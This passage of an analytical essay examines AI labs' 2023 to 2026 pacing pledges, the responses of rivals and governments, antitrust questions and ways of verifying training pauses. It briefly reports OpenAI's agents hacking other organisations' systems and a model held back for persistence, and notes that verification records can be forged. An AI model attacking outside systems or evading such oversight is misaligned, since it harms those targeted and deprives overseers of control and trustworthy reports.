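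According to Metz, Mickle and Isaac in the New York Times, Altman complained in the email that the paper seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's approach. He considered this dangerous for the company, particularly because the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, was investigating the data OpenAI had used to build its technology. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

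OpenAI's senior leaders, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, then discussed removing Toner from the board. In a deposition two years later, Sutskever could not recall what the paper had criticised but remembered that it praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and said he had at one point supported removing her or asking her to leave.

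Accounts of what Altman did next conflict. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser, citing the New York Times, reported that he called other directors and said one of them, Tasha McCauley, wanted Toner to go, according to people familiar with the conversations. McCauley told her colleagues this was "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson said the story differed significantly from Altman's recollection. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relayed a similar account from the New Yorker, which relied on a single source.

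The board fired Altman on 17 November, and he returned within days. The directors had argued with him about vacant board seats and worried that he was not telling them everything about a planned chip business, so the firing was not just over a paper about signals.

In the email, Altman was concerned about how Anthropic's restraint made OpenAI look to a regulator. He was not disputing whether Anthropic had held back or what it might be training at the time. More than a year earlier, when few people knew Claude existed, Anthropic had decided to delay it, so the decision could hardly have been meant as a message to the Federal Trade Commission. The delay became a problem for OpenAI only after one of OpenAI's directors helped write a paper praising it.

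OpenAI could also lose employees to a competitor with a better reputation for caution. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superhuman AI, left after complaining that the company had not given his team the resources it had promised. Fortune (2024) noted that he then joined Anthropic, which Toner had praised. There is no sign that the CSET paper influenced him.

The quarrel is limited evidence that labs watch each other's signals. Most chief executives would be angry if a director publicly criticised the company during a federal investigation, and Altman might have reacted just as strongly to a paper that never mentioned Anthropic. The two companies also had a difficult history. Three people told Metz and colleagues that Anthropic's founders had tried to get the board to remove Altman before leaving OpenAI, though Anthropic denied it. Nothing in the reported parts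 of his email suggests that OpenAI considered training faster or slower in response to Anthropic's actions.

### Did anyone rely on Anthropic holding back?

The idea that Anthropic preferred not to be first had reached the public well before Claude 3. Wiblin took his description of the company from a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. So a competitor could have heard some version of the idea without knowing Amodei or Anthropic's investors.

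Suleyman had apparently not heard the claim, and he rejected the part about training at once. He may well have been right about that part, since by Gwern's account Amodei's policy was to build models at or beyond the frontier and hold back only on releasing them. Suleyman softened his answer by saying that he respected Anthropic and did not know what it had said about itself. But six months before Claude 3, he was clearly not planning on Anthropic training smaller models than everyone else.

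CSET took a more favourable view of Anthropic the following month, but it was judging the company's past decision to delay a chatbot's release, which had put Anthropic at some disadvantage. Suleyman wanted to know what Anthropic would train next, and the delay was little evidence of that.

OpenAI had the most to gain from believing that Anthropic would stay behind, because it could then have taken its time over GPT-4's successor. It did take a long time, but its shortage of chips and the long preparation for GPT-4.5 are a simpler explanation. OpenAI also had to consider Google, which nobody thought had promised to stay behind.

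During the argument over Claude 3, one participant guessed that OpenAI might have released products faster because it saw Anthropic as a threat, even though Anthropic was holding back and not trying to beat it to market. This is plausible, because a lab is likely to worry more about what a competitor has built than about what the competitor has promised.

OpenAI announced in late May 2024 that its next big training run had begun, less than three months after Claude 3 came out. Claude 3 did not set off the run, because the team had started the project about a year earlier. It might have made OpenAI hurry, but the resulting model was late.

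A lab can change its release dates more quickly than its training plans, and OpenAI changed its release dates in response to DeepSeek's R1. If OpenAI reacted to Claude 3, it more likely changed its release schedule for spring 2024 than its training plans.

Even a clear reaction to Claude 3 would not show that a competitor had believed in Anthropic's restraint, because any strong new model puts pressure on other labs, whether or not they expected it. Evidence that the reported commitment mattered would have to show that a competitor postponed a model or cut a budget because it expected Anthropic to stay behind, then reversed that decision in March 2024. The people known to have felt misled by Claude 3 were an investor, AI safety researchers and other outside observers, none of whom ran a competing lab.

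## How competitors and governments took the 2026 announcements

Suleyman had answered OpenAI's 2023 denial with "Come on". When Amodei published his essay on 12 September 2026, the heads of three competing labs responded within hours, and all of them agreed with him. But the essay mainly called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei made only one promise about Anthropic's own conduct, to let in outside evaluators, and did not claim that Anthropic had stopped training anything. Competitors had no such claim to assess until 30 November, when he announced the delayed training run.

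### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis agreed to

Musk replied first, writing on X that he agreed (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Altman then wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access a great idea and said, "we will do the same". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also agreed publicly that day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

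Altman's promise is the clearest example of reciprocity in 2026. Amodei had asked governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's commitment. OpenAI said that day that it would match it without government involvement, and in mid-November it announced agreements with four outside assessors. Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason, because OpenAI's agents had hacked another company in July, which gave it reasons of its own to bring in outside assessors.

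Admitting evaluators doesn't slow a lab down, though. Amodei had also asked frontier companies to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and Altman's post mentioned no rate, date or training run. Musk only said he agreed, and he had signed the 2023 pause letter while buying chips for a new lab. Even a lab that planned to train as fast as possible would have lost nothing by endorsing the essay, in which Amodei assured readers that progress "will still seem fast".

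### Trump and the race with China

President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown the next day. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and said they came from "negative forces" (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). On 14 September he pushed back for the third time in three days, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

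Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed Trump's position to his wish for the United States to stay dominant in its competition with China. Someone who fears being overtaken has little need to ask whether a lab is sincere. They would see a real slowdown at a US lab as bad news and would have nothing to object to if the lab weren't slowing down.

Trump questioned the labs' motives. He called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why industry leaders would want rules that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He found the request suspicious because it would hurt the labs, though that would normally make it easier to believe. According to Garekar, Trump's allies called the labs' concerns overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest is hard to reconcile with Trump's prediction of bankruptcy unless the rules would hurt smaller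 companies more than the leaders.

The fear of being overtaken is also a poor argument against a delay as short as Anthropic's. Chinese models trail US models by roughly three to seven months. If every US lab stopped for six weeks while Chinese labs kept their pace, the gap would shrink to about seven weeks to five and a half months. Anthropic was only one lab, and its two main US rivals were still training. The argument is much stronger against a slowdown lasting years.

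Amodei shares part of Trump's premise, since he cites the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to pause outright. But he thinks the United States can restrain China in other ways and has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

Coordination with China, which Amodei had hoped for, made a little progress. In late September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Days later Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but neither country can use it to check whether the other's labs have slowed down.

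### An accord with no speed limit

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

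Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and treated the matter as settled. His reaction was closer to indifference than to hostility, and implied that companies may be careful if they want to, without the government having to act. The vice president responded similarly that day, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

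Meta had not joined the exchange of 12 September. At the signing, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits do not by themselves limit how fast a company trains. Microsoft was not among the six signatories. As far as is known, neither it nor any leading Chinese lab had publicly taken up Amodei's proposal by early December.

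The accord probably did little to reassure competitors about one another's pace, because none of them had promised to slow down. It may have helped outside evaluators, because six companies, including two that had said nothing about evaluators on 12 September, had now endorsed outside evaluation in front of the president and would find it more embarrassing to refuse it later.

Washington's attitude also affects how much others can learn from a lab's restraint. By September, Trump was attacking Amodei personally, and the government disliked talk of slowing down. Anthropic had something to lose politically when it announced its delay two months later, which makes the announcement somewhat more believable than it would have been under a sympathetic president.

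### Publicity, profit and self-regulation

Many of the people who dismissed Amodei's essay did not think he was lying. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that concern for safety comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions. He writes that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

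Karpf also noticed that almost everyone reads such an essay according to what they already think of Amodei, seeing either responsible leadership or more salesmanship from a huckster. Competitors presumably do the same. If so, the replies of 12 September reflect what each chief executive already thought, or wanted the public to hear, more than anything they learned from the essay.

His main objection was to self-regulation. He thought every proposal benefited Anthropic by requiring other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. He also thought Anthropic could revise its proposals whenever they became inconvenient. He pointed out that the bank supervisors Amodei cited as a precedent are there because the government requires it.

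Karpf's criticism is persuasive about unenforceable promises but less so about Amodei's aims, because Amodei wanted binding rules, including a law that would let a government block training. Such rules can be good even if they also suit the company that proposes them.

In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) gave a more commercial explanation, suggesting that spending billions on a race to build the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. The timing gives this some support. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and an industry-wide slowdown would let every leading lab spend less without falling behind. Amodei had also promised that coordinated pacing would not require labs to give up commercial advantage. But a business motive explains the call for a joint slowdown much better than it explains a delay that Anthropic undertook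 alone.

Regulators had similar suspicions. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to development. The two requests aren't contradictory, since a lab that wants a binding limit might accept an agreement between companies until Congress acts. But companies hoping to limit competition would also make both requests. The Trump administration complained that the leading companies were protecting themselves from new rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

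### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI's second pause, disclosed on 25 September, drew much less response from competitors than Amodei's essay had. No rival lab is known to have offered to stop as well. OpenAI had stopped because its own agents had misbehaved again, and a rival could see this as OpenAI's problem. Amodei had argued against this attitude after the July incident, writing that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to them.

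OpenAI's product launches during the pause made it easier for competitors to doubt that the company was slowing down. On 29 September, while training of its most capable models was stopped, it launched a range of products, including a personal assistant, at its annual developer conference. Basu described them as designed to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. The day before the conference, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of that model's persistence. The launches didn't break any promise, because the pause never covered what OpenAI sold to customers.

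As Basu noted, the New York Times reported while Altman was speaking that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first attacked other organisations' systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's pauses look more like a response to incidents it could no longer ignore than a policy of caution. It would then be quite believable that the pauses happened, but they would be weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when nothing had gone wrong.

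Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay appears to be a sacrifice that Anthropic had not made, but OpenAI still had private investors willing to fund it. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI may also have had ordinary financial reasons to wait, particularly because it would have to explain two recent training pauses to investors.

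### The response to Anthropic's delay

In a 1 December article on Anthropic's delay, Gangwar asked whether any other lab would do the same. By 5 December, none had publicly done so. Five days is little time to reschedule a training run, so the lack of matching delays is not yet strong evidence of whether competitors believed the announcement.

On 30 November, OpenAI published a proposal by Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and require adequate safeguards before anyone passed each limit. Mowshowitz covered the proposal in his review of Amodei's essay, under the heading "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". OpenAI must have prepared most of the proposal before it could read the essay, so the proposal was probably not a reply. It called for a joint rule and did not delay any of OpenAI's own training runs. Anthropic answered within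 days by arguing about the measure OpenAI had suggested.

Independent commentators had more to say. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post, thought readers should consider the delay alongside Anthropic's other sacrifices, such as moving researchers from improving capabilities to safety work. Mowshowitz was more guarded, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't see.

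The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, tried to estimate how much Anthropic had given up with its six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay and AI progress depends on more than the pretraining run.

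In the same model, the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model in its own research matters more. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. Lifland warned that all of these estimates are very uncertain.

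Lifland's figure of two to three days doesn't contradict Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial", because they were measuring different things. Amodei compared the delay with the gap between US labs. A few weeks' delay in the next Claude model can decide which lab is in first place, so it matters to a competitor planning its next launch. Lifland asked when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on the whole field. A delay can therefore be a real concession to rivals and still do almost nothing to reduce the danger that Amodei gave as the reason for it.

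Lifland called the essay "a step in the right direction" but disagreed with Amodei about what would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He thinks the United States should resume development only if China's government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

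Trump and Lifland draw opposite conclusions from the fact that China is not far behind. Trump thinks the United States can't risk slowing down. Lifland thinks it can't slow down for long enough unless China does too, so it should stop early and use the pause as a signal to Beijing. A six-week postponement at one company, with research continuing, is unlikely to convince Beijing.

### What the labs did between September and December

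By early December, several of the labs that had talked about pacing, or had heard others do so, had released stronger models.

| Lab | What it held back | Stated cause | Stronger models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | A higher safety standard, no incident | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October; release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A new incident; GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour | GPT-6.2 Astra |
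| Google | Nothing announced | None | Gemini 4 Argon; Gemini 4 Carbon, at first for selected users |
| Moonshot | Nothing announced | None | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Anthropic is the only lab in the table that delayed a training run without an incident to explain it. By mid-November it was also in first place, after two months of telling others to slow down. A competitor who judged Anthropic by its releases between the two essays would have had good reason to ignore the first essay.

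Google's response is the hardest to interpret. Hassabis had endorsed pacing, and less than three weeks later Google released Gemini 4 Argon, while OpenAI's training was still stopped or had only just resumed. The timing doesn't show that Google was taking advantage of the pause, because Google must have trained the model well before OpenAI paused, and it badly needed a release after falling behind earlier in the year.

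A run as long as GPT-4's that started on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, would have finished no earlier than 12 December, and safety testing would have followed. The large pretraining runs behind the autumn's models had therefore almost certainly started before anyone endorsed pacing. The releases show that the labs did not hold back finished models for the sake of pacing, apart from GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether any lab started, postponed or shrank a large run after 12 September.

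A lab can do a useful amount of reinforcement learning in weeks. OpenAI restarted it on 1 October and released GPT-6.2 Astra about six or seven weeks later, so some of the new model's ability may well come from training done after Altman's endorsement. Even so, OpenAI had not broken its word, because Altman had agreed that labs should pace the frontier, and Amodei's definition of pacing allowed training to continue. It is difficult to name any release that would have contradicted what Altman, Musk or Hassabis said in September.

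The most informative releases will come in 2027, because a large training run that began during Anthropic's delay would probably produce a model that spring or later. If Google or OpenAI then releases a model much bigger than its predecessor, and its training is known to have started during the delay, that will show that the company kept training while Anthropic waited, but not that it disbelieved Anthropic.

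### Agreement as evidence of a cartel

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's lab, now owned by SpaceX) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The plaintiffs argue that the offence lies in the replies to Amodei. He called for the industry to cooperate in slowing down, and three chief rivals publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this amounted to an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", and that subscribers would get less for their money because the models they pay for would improve more slowly. Huamani reported that the plaintiffs object to the companies making such an agreement without government regulation or an antitrust exemption, but not to their asking the government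 for either.

Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. This is an odd argument to make alongside a claim for damage caused by slower improvement. His consistent objection is to the companies deciding the pace between themselves, whatever pace they choose.

The case has an obvious weakness, because US courts generally need more than parallel behaviour or similar public statements to find an agreement, and none of the four companies had promised to slow down. Altman had promised to match Anthropic's evaluators, but that doesn't directly affect how quickly ChatGPT improves. The plaintiffs would also have to show harm, but three of the four companies released stronger models within the next two months.

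To reassure a competitor, a lab needs its statement to sound like a commitment that depends on what the competitor does, but to defend itself in court, it needs to show that the same statement committed it to nothing. The releases that give competitors reason to doubt the endorsements are therefore useful evidence for the defence.

The lawsuit may also have changed what labs were willing to say. If Google had responded to Anthropic's delay on 30 November by announcing an equal one, it would have given the plaintiffs a much better example than anything from September. A defendant's silence may therefore reflect legal advice as easily as indifference. There is no direct evidence of this, and the lawsuit did not stop OpenAI from publicly proposing agreed limits the same day.

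A company acting alone faces less legal risk, because a unilateral decision is not an agreement. Amodei called the evaluator commitment unilateral in September and described Anthropic's November measures as "voluntary and unilateral". He may simply have wanted credit for going first, but the wording also helps legally, though it would not help two labs that will each stop only if the other does.

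### Whether labs need an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, writing in the September essay that it would help if the government mediated discussions between labs, or at least enabled them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that it did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence".

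They were probably talking about different steps rather than disagreeing. Altman was right that a lab needs no waiver to admit evaluators and publish safety evidence, which it can do without asking its rivals, but it cannot set a common limit on the pace of development by itself. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about what Law360 described as a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a narrow waiver for conversations.

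The labs were unlikely to get an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, who had questioned Altman about a moratorium in 2023, said there was "no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history collaborate free of antitrust law. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse but proposed a way to structure safety talks in the meantime.

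The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement between AI firms to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities needed special protection. The most common answer was that no exemption was needed, but that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they show the range of expert opinion better than they show how common each view was.

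Several thought courts could handle the matter under the rule of reason, in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting organisation might work within existing law, but admitted that fear of legal trouble could discourage useful cooperation. Only one or so would consider a formal exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one would become a slippery slope.

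One contributor raised the most serious difficulty by doubting that safety can count as a benefit at all. In the National Society of Professional Engineers case of 1978, the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for an agreement among engineers not to compete on price. If the same reasoning applies to AI, labs would have to defend an agreed slowdown by showing that it was good for competition, not that it made people safer. This contributor preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can withdraw guidance once it is out of date.

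Antitrust law probably leaves labs free to take the steps that reassure competitors least. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection. Sharing methods for testing models is a natural candidate for these routes. An agreement to stop training on the same date would keep two labs from waiting for each other, but it is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

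Before acting on a plan, a lab could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department tells a company whether it intends to challenge the plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One of the Chamber's contributors thought a business review letter would suit the issue well, but wished for more confidence in today's agencies. The FTC's chair already doubts the labs' sincerity, so a lab might reasonably fear that asking would invite an investigation.

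## What a competitor can check for itself

Labs risk antitrust trouble if they privately exchange training schedules, so a competitor that doubts an announced pause has to look for evidence elsewhere. It can watch what the other lab buys, builds, advertises and releases. If that lab has given outside evaluators access, the competitor can also read what they publish.

### Signs visible from outside

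Most of the evidence open to outsiders concerns what a lab could train, not what it is training.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | The largest run a lab could attempt | Often months before the chips are working | Labs also rent chips, and need many of them to serve users |
| Data-centre construction and power | The size of a future cluster | Often a year or more ahead | Construction gives no clue to what the chips will compute |
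| Cloud spending | How much computing a lab rents | Usually after the quarter has ended | One bill can cover research, training and customers |
| Hiring | Which kinds of work a lab wants to expand | When the advertisement appears | A lab may advertise long before the work starts |
| Trademark filings | Names a lab may use | Before training, or never | OpenAI applied for "GPT-5" in July 2023, more than two years before releasing a model of that name |
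| Leaks | Schedules and failures of unreleased models | Weeks to years late | False rumours look much the same, as with GPT-5 in November 2023 |
| Staff who change employer | What the lab was doing when they left | Weeks or months late | Their knowledge ages, and they may not share trade secrets |
| Released models | What the lab was able to build | Months after training | The lab may already have something stronger |

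Chip counts seem the most solid of these, but a competitor can easily count the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the computing a developer uses from the computing it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. The estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* cover five leading developers, but they combine research, training and serving users in one total. That total would not change if a developer paused training and used the freed chips to serve customers.

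Job advertisements are easy to track, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of those from Anthropic and OpenAI. But a competitor can learn little from them about a short pause, because a lab that has postponed a training run until January still needs engineers for it.

Former employees are probably a competitor's best source. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic may know whether a large run was under way on their last day, and California, where both companies are based, generally won't enforce agreements that stop people joining a competitor. The researcher can't lawfully pass on trade secrets, and a careful new employer won't ask for them. But some information very likely gets through anyway, because a researcher who knows that a rival is close to a launch will find it hard to argue for taking more time.

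### The chips a larger run needs

Chip counts are most useful for ruling out training runs. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute, about the increase OpenAI later described for GPT-4.5, would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations, since GPT-4 needed an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. If each Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run would take 5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 5.8 million chip-days. A cluster of 25,000 chips would need 231 days.

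The assumed speed of the H100 is reasonable. The chip's theoretical peak in the number format commonly used for training is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the calculation assumes that the lab gets 40% of that. At 30% the run would take 309 days, and at 50% it would take 185.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's compute, but the estimate fits the leaked account of 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. Each chip would have had to sustain about 10¹⁴ operations a second, a little under a third of the A100's peak. Transformer gives a more pessimistic estimate, that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need 800,000 H100s. At that rate, a run ten times the size of GPT-4's would need 80,000 H100s, assuming the same training time as GPT-4. That is about 7.6 million chip-days, or 304 days on 25,000 chips.

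So 25,000 H100s is close to the minimum for a run this large. By the main estimate, a lab with fewer than about 21,000 would need more than nine months, and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than that make poor economic sense. A competitor that knew a lab had only 10,000 could safely dismiss rumours of such a run.

The same arithmetic helps explain OpenAI's 2023 denial. On the cluster that trained GPT-4, a run ten times as large would have taken 900 to 1,000 days. OpenAI needed H100s, and the supply was only starting to grow. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6 times a year in 2023, led by the H100, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With supply growing so fast in 2023, waiting a year for a better cluster made far more sense than starting on the old one.

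Competitors did not have the leaked figures in April 2023, but any lab that had trained a large model could have made a rough version of this calculation and concluded that OpenAI was very unlikely to be far into a giant training run. Such a lab would have learned little from Altman's denial.

The shortage doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI could have trained a model twice as large as GPT-4. That would have taken 180 to 200 days on the old cluster, so a run started on the day of the MIT event would have finished in October. OpenAI evidently had better uses for its chips, such as serving a very popular product and developing cheaper models. The denial therefore reflected a lack of hardware for a much larger model and a business decision not to train one twice the size, rather than the restraint that the open letter asked for.

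By 2026 this kind of check had become much weaker. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported his post, along with the view of Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that as research becomes more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

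A run of that size needs 2.9 million chip-days, or 116 days on 25,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s and OpenAI's share at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025. If both figures describe roughly the same supply, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100s. A 25,000-chip cluster for a frontier run could then be about 1% of its chips, while the outside estimate has a range of 1 million chips, 40 times the size of the cluster.

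### Why idle chips are hard to infer

A lab that stops a training run usually switches the cluster to experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise from outside because much of it consists of a model producing answers, as it does when serving customers.

Electricity use can help a little in checking whether a lab is training a large model. A cluster of 25,000 H100s draws roughly 30 to 40 megawatts, including servers and cooling. A large pretraining run keeps that load high day and night, while the load from serving users rises and falls with demand. But a lab can easily keep the load steady without a large pretraining run by running experiments while users are asleep.

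The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* observed of OpenAI's slowdown that the company's own numbers "show the compute finding somewhere else to go". A rival would also struggle to notice a six-week delay in one run from a lab's total compute spending, because overall growth can hide it. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing by a factor of four a year, or about 17% every six weeks.

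Knowing how a lab divides its computing would be more useful. Anthropic has proposed that labs publish this, and gave a first snapshot of its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It also warned that the numbers would shift if labs coordinated on pacing. A competitor would hope to see that shift, since a pause that left the division unchanged would achieve very little.

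Someone still has to decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to get around it. Counting everything a lab does would be simplest, but they propose excluding some safety and product work so that a lab under a limit can continue it. They would rather wrongly count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, and they would drop some of the exclusions if these prove too hard to judge.

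A limit that counted compute for both pretraining and reinforcement learning would be much stricter than either company's 2026 announcements. A lab that postponed pretraining and used the chips for reinforcement learning instead would use just as much of its allowance.

### Proving what the chips did

A lab could in principle prove how it used its chips. In a technique called proof of learning, a developer saves copies of a model at regular intervals during training, with a record of the data used between them. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training and checks that it arrives at nearly the same model. The verifier doesn't need to repeat much of the training. If 1% of the intervals were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

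Showing that a training run happened is easier than showing that none did. To prove that it has stopped training larger models, a lab has to account for all its chip time, including time spent on customers' private conversations, and show that it has no other chips. Suppose a lab with the equivalent of 2 million H100s accounts for 98% of them. The remaining 40,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days.

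Repeating a training run on different hardware doesn't give exactly the same result, so a verifier checking a lab's training records has to allow some error. Researchers have found ways to forge records that fall within that margin. Rerunning the training also requires the lab to show somebody the model and the data, which are among the things it most wants to hide from competitors.

Even perfect accounting would measure only how much computing a lab used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that better models would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods such as reasoning. McCandlish's disclosure makes the problem worse, because if algorithms improve fast enough, a lab can prove that its training runs are no larger than last year's and still have a much stronger model.

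### Evaluators inside the labs

People inside a lab can see things that chip counts don't show. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and on 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team can, and Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

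METR studied how fast Anthropic was developing AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster, so competitors are the readers Anthropic wanted to keep from seeing the evidence.

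METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined the danger from AI agents used inside the labs. METR reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The difference suggests that labs will let evaluators publish a good deal about safety but much less about speed.

A stopped run should be easier to confirm than a rate of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast, but Brinsa notes that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised the team. Whether a particular run is under way is usually a yes-or-no question, and answering it reveals little about how the lab trains its models. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence, so a competitor could probably learn whether a run had stopped.

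METR also saw enough to confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the reason for Anthropic's acceleration. An evaluator who can judge that can very likely judge whether a big run has started. Finding a run that the lab has left out of its records is harder. Six people using internal tools every day would be more likely to notice one than a visitor who reads the documents a lab chooses to hand over, but they might still miss a small team using rented chips.

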